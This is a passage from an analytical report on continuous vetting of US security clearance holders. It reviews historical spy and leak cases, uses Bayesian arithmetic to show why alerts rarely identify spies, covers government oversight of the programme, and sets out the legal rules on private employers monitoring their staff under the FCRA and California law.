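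John Walker also had money trouble when he first sold Navy secrets, so a credit check might have flagged him at the start. Any automated checks on him would have ended with his clearance when he left the Navy. After that, they could have exposed him only through the people who supplied him, such as Jerry Whitworth, a friend still in the service. Walker left because he feared a reinvestigation, so more frequent checks might have driven him out sooner, but he might also have recruited a replacement sooner. His former wife, Barbara, eventually reported him to the FBI, years after she had gone with him to drop off material for the Soviets.

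### Spies and leakers with a cause

Financial records reveal much less about people who act from conviction. Among those who began spying since 1990, 35 percent acted only or mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, almost as many as the 37 percent who mainly wanted money. In the 1980s, the figures were 18 percent for loyalty and 63 percent for money. Checks designed around the spies of the 1980s are therefore less suited to detecting the later ones.

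Trained agents in this group know how to hide their trips from travel records. In March 1985 Montes and the friend who had recruited her flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports for a flight to Prague. They then used a second set of false papers to travel to Cuba for training. Accurate records under their real names would have shown only two graduate students taking a trip to Spain. The Cubans also had them practise for polygraph tests. Montes then spent about 17 years reporting to Cuba and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on the country.

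Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years. They met their contacts in Mexico, Brazil, Jamaica and other countries, so their travel left records, but none of these is an unusual place for a holiday. Most of the alarming facts about Myers dated from before he got his clearance. He had killed a teenager in a car accident, grown marijuana in the basement and visited Cuba illegally. A check for new problems would not pick these up, so they were matters for his first background investigation.

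Leakers who want the public to see what they have taken are a separate group. An essay published by the CIA distinguishes leaking from espionage and links the growth of leaking since 2003 to the internet, mobile devices and social media. The offender studies cover few such leakers, so any conclusion about them rests far more on individual cases than on statistics. In the Defense Department study, 63 of the 83 offenders sent or tried to send material to a foreign recipient, and only 3 gave it to journalists.

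The most important case is Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency and copied a very large number of classified files. Newspapers began to publish them in June 2013. The public accounts describe no arrest, bad debt or suspicious payment that would have exposed him. The most obvious outside record was of his flight to Hong Kong in May, but he had already copied the files. A log of his activity on the agency's own network would have been much more likely to reveal the copying in time.

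Yet Snowden comes up constantly in arguments for continuous evaluation. Luckey and colleagues list him and Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, among the people whose actions gave new momentum to work on insider threats. Such large leaks understandably led officials to review the whole vetting system, but they are poor evidence for checking credit and court records in particular.

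### People who share secrets for status or affection

Some people give away secrets to impress others. Recognition was a motive for 18 of the 67 offenders who began since 1990, though it was the main motive for only one of them. In the earliest group, it was a motive for 2 of 68. Wanting to be admired doesn't normally produce a public record unless it leads to trouble with the police.

Jack Teixeira, a young technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress its members. The Defense Department had announced in October 2021 that all its clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting. Teixeira should therefore have been covered throughout, though this is inferred from the announcement, not from a published finding about his file. If he was covered, the automated checks did not stop him.

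The most relevant outside record was the local police's refusal to give Teixeira a firearms card because of threatening remarks he made at school in 2018. The refusal came before he joined the Guard, so the time to weigh it was when he first applied for a clearance.

Teixeira's colleagues had much more recent evidence. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Supervisors had told him to stop taking notes on classified material and stop exploring it. Some of those who knew the most did not pass on the full details, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a proper report would probably have ended the leak several months earlier.

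Some of Teixeira's colleagues saw a possible security breach in their own office and still held back from reporting it. People who don't report a coworker usually doubt that a private trouble has anything to do with security, but that doesn't explain this case. More outside data would not have fixed this failure to report.

Romance can have a similar effect to a wish for status. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011 and began an affair with her. He later gave her classified information. Bishop was supposed to disclose his foreign contacts, but he listed her under a man's version of her name, so a database built from such forms would have contained the same false name. He requested a divorce in 2012, after the affair had begun, and divorce is too common to be much of a clue anyway.

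### Two cases from 2025

Joseph Schmidt, a former Army intelligence sergeant, pleaded guilty in June 2025 to attempting to give military secrets to China. He had already left the Army when he acted, so no employer was still monitoring his clearance. MacGlashing concedes this in *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, a sponsored article for a company that sells security software, after offering Schmidt as an example of the gap that continuous vetting should close.

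Schmidt travelled to Hong Kong with a secure-access device and a set of classified briefings that he had kept. A travel check might have detected the trip if he had still been enrolled, but a former soldier's visit to Hong Kong would have meant little to anyone who didn't know what he was carrying. Recovering the device and briefings when he left the military would have protected them more directly, whatever his motive.

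The other case involved sabotage and alleged copying of files at Opexus, a company that manages data for federal agencies. It is one of the few cases in which a public record led to a warning before the main harm. Opexus had hired twin brothers as engineers in 2023 and 2024, although both had been convicted in federal court about ten years earlier of wire fraud and hacking the State Department. In February 2025 one of them applied for another post that required a background check, and an agency warned the company about both.

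Opexus called a meeting to dismiss the brothers but left at least one of them with access to its systems. Within minutes, according to MacGlashing, he had deleted between 33 and 96 federal databases, and he allegedly copied about 1,800 files to a USB drive. A check at hiring would have found the conviction, so this was a failure of initial screening more than a gap between investigations. The alert was correct and early but did not prevent the damage.

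### When the response is part of the risk

The Opexus case is extreme, but setbacks at work are common among people who betray an employer. In the Defense Department study, a setback such as a demotion, refused leave or a revoked clearance contributed to the decision of 20 of the 83 offenders. Revenge was a motive for 13 people.

Brian Orr, an Air Force computer engineer, lost his access to classified work in 2011. He retired and took technical material on the network that controls military satellites, which he later sold for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer, left with a store of classified documents after becoming unhappy with his retirement terms.

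Revoking a clearance over a debt or an arrest could in principle create the same kind of grievance. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because the studies count only people who stole something, and thousands of others lose jobs or clearances without stealing anything. But an employer can easily reduce the risk by cutting off access and collecting its documents before breaking the news. Jaros and colleagues also recommended teaching the people who issue disciplinary notices how to calm conflicts, and having security staff on hand when somebody is dismissed.

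### How offenders came to light

The record of how officials caught spies is incomplete because agencies protect their methods. For spies who began since 1990, surveillance and tips account for 62 of the 107 known methods of detection, or 58 percent. Herbig also mentions financial analysis of people already under suspicion. Using bank records to build a case against one suspect is much easier than finding that suspect among millions of clearance holders.

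People around the offenders often knew something. In 32 of the 83 Defense Department cases, somebody had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those, somebody reported it. Twenty-one offenders had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance about what they were doing. The study has no comparison group for these signs either, and plenty of innocent people worry their colleagues. But telling a friend about a theft of secrets is much more directly connected to the offence than missing a credit card payment is.

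Formal vetting has a poor record of catching active spies. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who were screened while spying and kept their clearances. Those were traditional investigations, but a careful spy with good credit could also pass automated checks, however often they ran.

The Navy Yard shooting did much to speed up continuous evaluation, but it did not involve espionage. A records check could find Aaron Alexis's arrests, so the case may support using such checks to prevent violence. However, some of the most urgent signs were outside those records, including his conversations with medical and security staff about mental health complaints in the month before the attack.

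None of the official accounts of the pilots or of continuous vetting credits the automated checks with catching a spy or a leaker. Officials might keep a counterintelligence success secret, particularly if disclosing it would reveal which database had led to the person. But the programme's supporters have had strong reason to publicise one, and have instead given examples involving attempted murder and terrorism.

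## What an alert says about a rare offence

The checks have no publicly known success against spies, but so few clearance holders are spies that we should expect roughly this result even if the checks work quite well. For the same reason, a check that identifies spies much better than chance will still flag thousands of other people for each spy it finds. This matters for the two premises the pilots did not test: that people with derogatory information on record are more likely to spy or leak, and that acting on that information prevents harm.

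### How much an alert changes the odds

The base rate is the share of clearance holders who are spying. Sensitivity is the share of spies the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-spies it flags. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are spies, is easy to confuse with sensitivity. If most spies have debts, a credit check may have high sensitivity, but that doesn't mean most people with debts are spies.

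Bayes' rule connects the four:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

Take a million clearance holders, ten of whom are active spies. Suppose that 0.4 percent of all holders raise an alert, and that spies are ten times as likely as others to do so. The 0.4 percent is close to the rate of valid alerts in the Defense Department's 2014–17 pilot, but the other numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. About 4,000 people would raise an alert. Each spy would have a 4 percent chance of being one of them, so on average the group would contain 0.4 of a spy:

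(0.04 × 0.00001) ÷ [(0.04 × 0.00001) + (0.004 × 0.99999)] = about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The alert raises the chance that the person is a spy from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The increase is tenfold only because the starting chance was so low. On average, 9.6 of the ten spies would have raised no alert. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions, per million clearance holders | People flagged | Spies among them | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
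|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One spy instead of ten | 4,000 | 0.04 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A hundred spies | 4,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Spies no likelier than others to raise an alert | 4,000 | 0.04 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every spy raises an alert | 4,010 | 10 | 1 in 400 |
| Looser rules flag ten times as many spies and non-spies | 40,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the agency lowers its thresholds without making the rules any better at distinguishing spies from other people. It catches more spies, but a person flagged by an alert is no more likely to be a spy than before.

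Published cases suggest that ten spies per million is a fairly high assumption. Herbig's 2017 study lists 67 people who began spying or leaking between 1990 and 2015, and about 38 of them, or about 1.5 a year, held a clearance at the time. If they stayed active for an average of three years, which is a guess, four or five were active at any one time among four to five million clearance holders, or about one per million. The example therefore assumes nine undetected spies for each one who was eventually caught. The true rate could be even higher, since nobody can count the spies who were never found.

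The assumption that spies are ten times as likely to raise an alert is also generous. Debt trouble would be ten times as common among the people in Herbig's study as among other clearance holders only if about 3 percent of the others had it. That is possible, because PERSEREC's beta test flagged just 3 percent of people for issues of any kind. But its rules excluded small debts, and some of the spies' debts might also have fallen below its thresholds.

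The big pilot did not report finding any spies, which is only weak evidence against the checks. At a rate of ten spies per million people, its 500,000 people would have included five. Each would have had about a 3.6 percent chance of a valid alert, so there was an 83 percent chance that none of them would have one. Finding a single spy would also have been only weak evidence for the checks.

A flagged person is more likely to be an offender when the offence is more common. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million had taken classified papers home, and that they too were ten times as likely as others to trigger an alert. About 1 in 100 flagged people would then have taken papers home. The base rates of such carelessness and of small leaks to friends or reporters are unknown, but very probably higher than that of espionage.

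### What RAND found about prediction

For the RAND study, Luckey and colleagues also reviewed research on predicting who would become an insider threat, and in 2017 they interviewed officials and companies working on the problem. They concluded that there was too little behavioural or technical data to build an effective predictive tool. Known offenders may be in prison or abroad, companies are reluctant to reveal their weaknesses, and agencies did not share the results of their pilots. Developers therefore had to model how an offender might behave instead of testing their systems on real cases.

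Part of the shortage is a lack of comparisons with people who did not offend. CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has a database of more than 1,000 insider cases. Its researchers studied 30 cases of computer sabotage and found that most of the offenders were disgruntled because their employer had not met their expectations. Like PERSEREC's offender studies, this study can't supply the false positive rate needed to apply Bayes' rule.

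One programme RAND examined, SCITE, was run by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. It was developing indicators of insider threats and models to forecast how accurate a detection system would be. Its managers told RAND that false alarms had overwhelmed the existing systems, and that the technical detectors had little connection with known risk indicators and had so far provided "little value". SCITE was then a year into its three-year term, so these comments describe the methods it set out to improve, not its final results.

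The most impressive figure in the study comes from the Defense Department's insider-threat analysis centre, which the department created after the Navy Yard shooting. The centre was testing a model that produced a daily risk report for senior managers, with a reported detection accuracy of 95 percent. Luckey and colleagues do not define that figure, and its meaning depends heavily on the definition:

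- If accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, a model that never flagged anyone would score 99.999 percent in the example of ten spies in a million.
- If the model catches 95 percent of spies and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 50,000 people, including 9.5 spies. The chance that a flagged person is a spy would be about 1 in 5,300.
- If 95 percent of the people it flagged were spies, it would be an extraordinary achievement, but that would be the positive predictive value, which people do not usually call accuracy.

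A model that caught 95 percent of spies would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 other people for at least half of those it flagged to be spies. There is also some doubt about what the centre counted as a correct detection. Its staff and other defence officials told RAND that performance was hard to measure because the pilots had addressed perceived threats rather than actual ones. The 95 percent figure may therefore reflect how often the model agreed with someone's judgement of who looked risky.

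Tests can make such models look better than they would be in use. Spies are so rare that researchers often train a model on equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders. If a test included 100 of each, a model with 95 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate would flag 100 people, of whom 95 would be offenders. Among clearance holders, only 1 in 5,300 of the people the same model flagged would be an offender. Twitchell and Fuller, in *Uncertainty in Security Analytics Research*, accept that balanced samples are sensible for training, but say that researchers should also judge the results against how common the offence really is. They add that the usual summary scores are better for comparing algorithms than for predicting how one will perform in a particular setting.

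The FBI developed analytics to predict which insiders would become threats, but the system did statistically worse than random, according to an official named Reidy. *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Reidy at second hand. If the system had been reliably worse than random, the bureau could have made it useful by reversing its answers. More likely, it had little predictive power and did badly by chance, but the quotation doesn't give the number of cases.

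Psychological theories of betrayal cannot yet predict who will spy or leak. A leading theory, the Critical Pathway Model, describes how a trusted employee becomes an attacker, but PERSEREC calls it a descriptive framework, not a predictive model. Many people could show the same early signs and never harm anyone.

### What defenders can reply

Supporters of continuous evaluation can accept this arithmetic and still defend the checks, since nobody proposes to arrest everyone with an alert. Luckey and colleagues say that an alert is only a possible sign of trouble and needs further analysis. They give the example of someone who misses several credit card payments because of a family medical emergency. In the Defense Department's pilot, adjudicators closed two-thirds of the completed cases in the person's favour, which suggests that they did not treat an alert as proof of guilt.

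A security officer could also use an alert as an easy first filter for deciding whose computer activity to examine. If the examination turned up a sign that was 100 times as common among spies as among others, the chance of espionage would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, assuming that the two signs are independent. A normal clearance review, however, assesses whether the person is dealing responsibly with the debt, so a spy with a credible repayment plan could pass. The filter would also miss 96 percent of spies, and the later steps would not examine them.

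Even a very small chance of finding a spy can justify a cheap review if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose each review costs $1,000 in staff time and 1 in 10,000 involves a spy. Agencies would then spend $10 million for each spy reviewed. If reviewers recognised only one in ten of those spies, the cost would be $100 million for each spy found. That might still be worthwhile, since some government experts have estimated the damage from insider disclosures in the billions of dollars. But the one-in-ten figure is a guess. If reviewers who look into a debt almost never discover espionage, the cost per spy found has no obvious upper limit.

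### Reliability as a goal in itself

Clearance rules do not require an agency to prove that somebody is likely to spy. The 13 guidelines cover judgement and reliability more broadly, and an agency may reasonably deny access to secrets to someone with a serious untreated drug problem. The pilot's alerts performed much better for that purpose. About 1 in 21 of the completed cases ended in a revocation, condition or warning, a rate hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000.

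This is probably the best defence of the programme, but it partly changes the question. The adjudicator judges the person unreliable on the basis of the same arrest or debt that set off the alert, so the 1 in 21 measures how often officials consider a problem disqualifying, not how often people with such problems go on to mishandle secrets. An agency could still defend the rule as a matter of policy, just as an airline might refuse to employ a pilot with a drink problem without waiting for a crash. But there is good evidence that alcohol impairs flying, and the link between a tax lien and a leak is much less clear.

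Another argument for continuous evaluation is that it could save money, whether or not it catches spies. Luckey and colleagues estimated that replacing reinvestigations with continuous evaluation, at $5 per person per month, would save about $28 billion over 25 years. All of the saving came from top secret clearances, for which a full investigation cost about $5,600. Investigations for secret clearances cost only about $433 each, so continuous evaluation would cost roughly $2 billion more than the reinvestigations it replaced. The estimate leaves out the cost of reviewing people in depth after an alert, so the real saving would be smaller.

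### Deterrence and self-reporting

Unpredictable checks might influence people who never set off an alert. Someone who knows that the security office will learn of an arrest within weeks may drink less before driving, or decide against a second job with a foreign company. This effect could be larger than that of the alerts, because it reaches every clearance holder.

The pilots' published results don't measure deterrence. John Walker feared a reinvestigation, which shows that a spy can take vetting seriously, but the fear did not stop him from spying. Monitoring is likely to deter some behaviours more than others. A person can choose not to drive drunk, but may have little control over a medical debt. A spy who takes no money and stays out of trouble has little reason to fear a search of credit and court records.

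Self-reporting should be easier to measure. If people expect the system to find an arrest anyway, they have more to gain from reporting it first, because an honest report counts in their favour. Defense Department officials predicted this effect, but the public results do not compare enrolled people's reports with those of similar people who had not yet enrolled. Some people may instead report less because they assume the government already knows.

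The number of alerts is hard to interpret. If the checks encourage honesty or better behaviour, the count of new, unreported issues should fall, but it would also fall if a data source stopped working. To claim a deterrent effect, a programme would have to track arrests, self-reports and alerts separately for the same people.

### What happens after an alert

Even if alerts did identify people more likely to offend, they would prevent harm only if the response worked. *Continuous Vetting*, DCSA's public description of the programme, presents it as a way to deal with problems before they grow, by working with the person or, in some cases, by suspending or revoking the clearance. This is plausible for debt, where early help can make a difference, but the description does not report how many people DCSA helped or what happened to them.

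Some alerts reduce risk by drawing attention to people who have left or no longer need access, as in 29 percent of the pilot's completed cases. Taking such a person off the list of clearance holders removes one way a leak could happen, whether or not they were ever likely to leak. But an agency could find these people without a credit check by comparing that list with its payroll and current assignments, which would also find those with no debts or arrests.

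Research on other insiders supports doing this quickly. CERT found that employees who steal intellectual property are most likely to do so within 30 days of leaving. Most of the saboteurs in its 30 cases attacked after losing their jobs. Luckey and colleagues therefore recommended more frequent monitoring around the end of someone's employment.

### The cost to people who are flagged

In the original example, the 4,000 flagged people include, on average, about 0.4 spies. Whether flagging the others does serious harm depends on what happens to them. If an analyst discards a mistaken alert in five minutes, the person may never know. If the agency suspended every flagged person's access for a month, it would lose more than 330 person-years of cleared work.

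Mistaken or irrelevant alerts can be very common at the first stage. The CIA told GAO that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it received from one check of criminal records were relevant to its staff. An agency with results like that must employ enough people to sort through the alerts or let them pile up. Delays can harm the people flagged, such as the contractors who could not change posts while their alerts were open.

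Even when an alert correctly identifies a trivial problem and adjudicators close the case favourably, they put a note on the record. The note may be harmless, or it may make the next adjudicator more suspicious when another minor problem comes up. The pilot's results do not show which happens more often. The trade site HSToday also warns that taking colleagues' reports at face value makes false accusations more likely, even when the person reporting believes the claim. Calling a report or alert an "insider threat" lead could make this worse, because it suggests a conclusion that the evidence can't support.

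The checks can also affect people they never flag. PERSEREC advised the Defense Department to consider the side effects of additional screening on applicants and current staff before expanding it significantly. Someone might put off seeing a psychiatrist or turn down a cleared job. But Luckey and colleagues also argue that automated checks may be less intrusive than reinvestigations, because they use much the same data and could keep people anonymous until something triggers an alert. That may well be true for a person with a clean record, but it would no longer hold if agencies added the medical and local records that the same study recommended making available.

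### What the government measures

ODNI oversees clearance vetting across the government, so it would be the natural body to work out whether the benefits justify these costs. When it began the first phase of the government-wide programme in October 2016, it had no plan for measuring how well the checks worked. In November 2017 GAO warned that, without such a plan, ODNI could not ensure that continuous evaluation was filling the gap between investigations. ODNI wanted to let the programme mature before choosing measures, and it still had none at the end of 2021.

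ODNI finally adopted three measures for continuous vetting in November 2023, according to GAO:

- the number and percentage of eligible people enrolled
- the number of new alerts
- the average time taken to resolve validated alerts

GAO accepted these three measures as clear, quantifiable and objective, and closed its recommendation. But none of them shows whether the programme reduces espionage, leaking or any other harm. A system that enrolled everyone, produced many alerts about small debts and closed them quickly would score well on all three.

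ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Performance Management Guidelines* (2022) define effectiveness measures as those that show whether an activity achieves its intended results, including the resolution of issues. The average time to resolve an alert measures only the speed of resolution. A measure of effectiveness would need to include what the agency decided and whether the problem got better or worse afterwards.

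GAO's later findings suggest that the gap goes beyond the choice of three numbers. *Priority Open Recommendations* (May 2025), a letter from GAO to the head of ODNI, still listed the use of performance measures among the clearance problems that ODNI had not fully addressed. That December GAO compared ODNI's oversight of clearances with 13 key practices for using evidence to manage a programme. ODNI generally followed one, on leaders' commitment, partially followed 11, and did not follow the one on generating new evidence. GAO also judged that ODNI's main goal, to "establish and maintain a trusted workforce", was too broad to measure results against.

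ODNI officials replied that the data they planned to collect under the newer standards would help them assess progress. Those data would need to be accurate, but in July 2026 GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that ODNI had still not dealt with the unreliability of its clearance statistics.

These GAO audits examined how continuous evaluation was managed. They did not test whether people with alerts are more likely to betray secrets, and better statistics on enrolment and timing would not answer that question.

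### How to find out

Comparing past offenders with their colleagues could test the third premise. Researchers would match each person who spied or leaked while holding a clearance with, say, ten colleagues of the same age, rank and clearance level. They would then apply the current business rules to everyone's records as they stood before the offence began. Herbig's 2017 study includes 147 people who held a clearance when their offences began, although many of the older records are probably gone. Old investigation files, which contain credit reports, could replace some of them.

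Comparing 80 offenders with 800 colleagues would be enough for a useful answer. If the rules flagged 20 of the offenders and 40 of the colleagues, alerts would be five times as common among offenders, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about three to eight. At ten spies per million, a flagged person would then have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a spy. A ratio close to one would cast serious doubt on the claim that alerts distinguish spies from their colleagues. Separate results for paid spies, ideological spies and leakers would also be valuable, though the groups would be small.

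The main weakness is that researchers can study only the offenders who were caught. If investigators found some of them through their financial records, the study would make those records look more revealing than they are. Researchers could check for this by leaving those cases out and seeing whether the ratio changed. Agencies could publish the ratio without disclosing their thresholds, so the need to keep the rules secret is not a good reason to withhold it.

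Testing whether the response to alerts prevents harm requires an experiment. DCSA often introduces new data sources in phases, as it is doing with the FBI's fingerprint service, and could choose at random which groups join first. It could then compare arrests, self-reports and security violations between people who had joined and people still waiting. This would also test deterrence directly, if people knew whether they were enrolled. In a second experiment, agencies could offer debt counselling to a random half of the people with moderate financial alerts, while giving everyone the usual review.

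Espionage is too rare to be the outcome measured in such an experiment. If 1 in 10,000 flagged people would otherwise go on to spy, researchers would need nearly half a million of them in each group to have a good chance of detecting that counselling had halved that rate. They would have to measure something more common, such as growing debts, later revocations or breaches of the rules on handling classified information. The breaches would be the most informative of these, because they are much closer to leaking than a missed loan payment is.

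## Which records a private employer may lawfully monitor

A private company in the United States can lawfully run a reduced version of these checks on its own staff. It can buy alerts about new arrests and court cases and, for some jobs, credit reports. It can't get the police, Treasury and border records that gave the government's checks much of their reach. How it may act on an alert depends heavily on where the employee works, and the rules are especially strict in California and New York City, where many AI companies have offices. Legislators wrote much of this law with hiring in mind, so how it applies to repeated checks on current staff is often unsettled.

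### What a company can get

The government's checks depend on signed consent and on laws that give its agencies access to official files. A Defense Department notice in the Federal Register (2014) lists what its continuous evaluation system could hold on people who had signed a recent version of the security questionnaire. Besides criminal and credit records, the list includes tax-return information, border crossings, bank balances, and boats and aircraft. Many of the financial items are meant to reveal unexplained wealth. A company could copy the consent form, but an employee's signature does not entitle the FBI or the Treasury to give records to a private employer.

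| Record | Can a private employer get it? | Main rule | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and state criminal files | Generally no | Federal and state laws reserve them for police and for employers that a statute names | Commercial searches of court and jail records |
| Suspicious activity and large-cash reports | No | Bank Secrecy Act | None |
| Credit files | Yes, with consent, unless state or city law forbids it | Fair Credit Reporting Act, plus state and city limits | Not needed: the credit bureaus sell reports to employers |
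| Court and jail records | Mostly yes | Public-records law; the Fair Credit Reporting Act if a screening firm supplies them | Not needed: commercial services monitor them |
| Foreign travel | No | Federal privacy law restricts border records | Staff reports and the company's own travel bookings |
| Other agencies' clearance records | No, apart from limited access for cleared contractors | Federal privacy law | Asking the employee |

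Some private employers, such as childcare providers, can use the official criminal files because a statute covers their line of work. An AI company does not qualify merely because its work is sensitive. Nor can it get the files informally from a police officer. Section 432.7 of California's Labor Code, in FindLaw's January 2025 text, bars people without legal authority from knowingly receiving police records of an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. California also makes it a crime to require employees to obtain their own state record and hand it over. New York generally forbids employers to require fingerprints, so they cannot set up a private version of the FBI's Rap Back service there.

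Commercial services fill part of this gap by monitoring jail bookings and court filings. InfoMart's *CCM FAQs* (2026), written for its clients' employees, describes a service that flags new arrests so that an employer can respond before a problem reaches the workplace. But these services usually match people by name and date of birth instead of fingerprints, and this matching is getting harder. In 2021 a California appeal court held that a county court's website should not let the public search criminal cases by date of birth or driving licence number. An employer there can expect more wrong matches than the government gets, or longer delays while paper files are checked.

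Private employers cannot search the Treasury's files, and this matters most for detecting paid espionage. Those files contain suspicious activity reports, which are rare but are the closest thing to a record of secret income. A bank that files one may not reveal that it exists, even to the client's employer.

Credit reports now contain less than they did in the pilots, because the three national bureaus removed civil judgments and tax liens from them in 2017 and 2018. To find large tax liens like those PERSEREC found in its beta test, a company would now have to search county records as well.

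### Repeated checks under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The main federal law on these checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs consumer reports. A report falls under the act if it comes from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply such reports to others. Credit bureaus and most background-screening firms qualify. A security officer who looks up an employee on a court website does not, so federal law is looser for a company that does its own searches. (California closes most of that gap.)

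The agency may supply a report only for a purpose the act permits. Employment is one, and the act defines it to include "retention as an employee", which covers checks on current staff. The employer must also certify to the agency that it will follow the act's rules and will not use the report to discriminate unlawfully.

Before obtaining a background report on an employee, the employer must give the employee a document that says only that it may obtain one, and get written permission. In 2017 the federal appeal court that covers California held that an employer had wilfully broken this rule by adding a liability waiver to the form. In 2019 it held that adding disclosures required by state law also broke the rule. A clause in an employment contract would therefore not be enough.

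Under federal law, one consent to background checks can probably cover the whole period of employment. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019), Federal Trade Commission staff took that view in 2011, provided that the disclosure is broad enough. A federal court in Pennsylvania also accepted a blanket consent in 2004 and allowed the employer to dismiss a worker who refused to sign one. Bloomberg Law's *Employers Need to Grasp Risks of Continuous Monitoring Services* suggests asking for consent that lasts throughout employment when hiring. A consent that mentions only a pre-employment check would be a weak basis for monitoring years later. InfoMart is more cautious and tells employees that screening laws require "a fresh, specific authorization" for ongoing checks.

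A screening firm must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. If it reports public records that could harm someone's employment, it must either notify the person at the time or keep strict procedures to ensure the records are complete and current. Arrest alerts are the records most likely to go out of date, because prosecutors may drop the case a week later.

**Before adverse action.** An employer must give the employee a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before dismissing them, denying them a promotion or making any other decision that harms them, if the decision is based even partly on the report. The act sets no minimum waiting time, though many employers allow five business days. Federal agencies, but not companies, can sometimes skip this notice to protect a national security investigation.

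After taking adverse action, the employer must send another notice that identifies the reporting agency and explains the employee's rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. If the employee disputes the report, the agency usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete what it can't verify. The act does not expressly require the employer to delay its decision until the investigation ends, but dismissing an employee over someone else's record would risk other legal claims.

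Repeated checks make errors more troublesome because the same mistake can return each month. Woodbury's *Continuous Evaluation and Credit Reports*, a law review article on security clearances, argues that credit bureaus have little financial reason to investigate disputes properly. It recommends a central record of issues that adjudicators have already resolved, so that the system does not flag them again. A private employer would need a similar record, or an employee could have to clear up the same mistaken debt every month.

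The act also has an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct at work or of compliance with an employer's existing written policies. It doesn't cover reports on creditworthiness. Under this exception, an outside investigator's report can fall outside the definition of a consumer report. The employer then needs no prior consent, but it must give the employee a summary if it takes action. A company might argue that a policy requiring staff to report arrests brings constant arrest monitoring within the exception. That argument looks weak, because it would let any employer avoid the consent rules by writing a policy.

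### The withdrawn circular on dossiers and scores

On 12 May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for the FCRA with the FTC, withdrew the clearest federal statement that these rules apply to current staff. That statement, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (October 2024), said that employers must follow the act when they buy files or risk scores on their workers. The bureau withdrew 66 other documents the same day, including guidance that criticised matching people by name alone.

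Withdrawing the circular did not change employers' duties, because it was never binding and the act itself covers employee retention and "any current or prospective employee". The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cites a new policy of issuing less guidance and a plan to reduce enforcement, and does not identify an error in the circular. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The FTC, the states and employees can still bring cases.

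The status of software that scores employees for risk is less certain. In 1997 FTC staff concluded that a company selling software for combining credit reports was not a consumer reporting agency, because the customer did the assembling. The circular argued that this reasoning no longer fits vendors that license and continually run their products. It gave weight to whether the vendor uses data from outside the employer, such as public records or other clients' files. On that view, the act probably covers a tool that adds arrests and debts to the score, but probably not one that analyses only the employer's own computer logs. Without the circular, that distinction is still a reasonable argument, but no agency backs it.

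### Consent in California

California has its own law on background reports, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Federal law uses the term "investigative" for reports based on interviews, but the California act covers information on a person's character or way of life from any source, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) explains, so it applies to an ordinary arrest alert. The employer must name the screening firm, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, get written consent, and provide a box the employee can tick to request a copy of the report.

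The law is unsettled on whether one consent can cover years of monitoring. The act requires disclosure "at any time before the report is procured". An employer can read this as allowing one early disclosure to cover all later reports. An employee can reply that the act refers to a single report, so each report needs its own consent. SHRM, the human resources association, takes the stricter view.

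In 2019, the legislature considered Assembly Bill 1008, which originally would have allowed one consent to cover ongoing reports in any job. The bill's proposed findings called existing law "ambiguous", but the legislature's own lawyers summarized that law as requiring new consent each time. By August, legislators had narrowed the bill to drivers for ride-hailing companies. FindLaw's January 2025 version of the consent section still contains no general permission for ongoing reports. JD Supra's *How Much Do You Really Want to Know* notes that the issue has led to litigation, particularly in California.

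The strict reading, which requires new consent for each report, is hard to apply to continuous monitoring. If every nightly search counts as a report, the employer would need consent every night. If only an alert counts, the employer would need consent for a report of an arrest before knowing that the arrest had happened. A court might avoid both results by treating monitoring as one continuing report, but this is not settled law. A cautious employer would get a separate consent for monitoring, renew it at fixed intervals, and get a new one if the screening firm changes.

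If an employer makes a mistake, an employee can claim $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, though the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. If 50 employees sued individually over the same defective form and won, the total would be at least $500,000. Seyfarth reports little case law on whether the penalty applies once per report or once per violation, and a per-violation penalty could multiply that sum. The state supreme court upheld the act in 2018 in *Connor v. First Student* and held that an employer may have to comply with both the act and the state's credit-reporting law for the same report, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

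Even if a company collects public records of arrests, lawsuits, tax liens or similar matters without using a screening firm, it must generally give the employee a copy, under another section that FindLaw reproduces.

### Arrests in California

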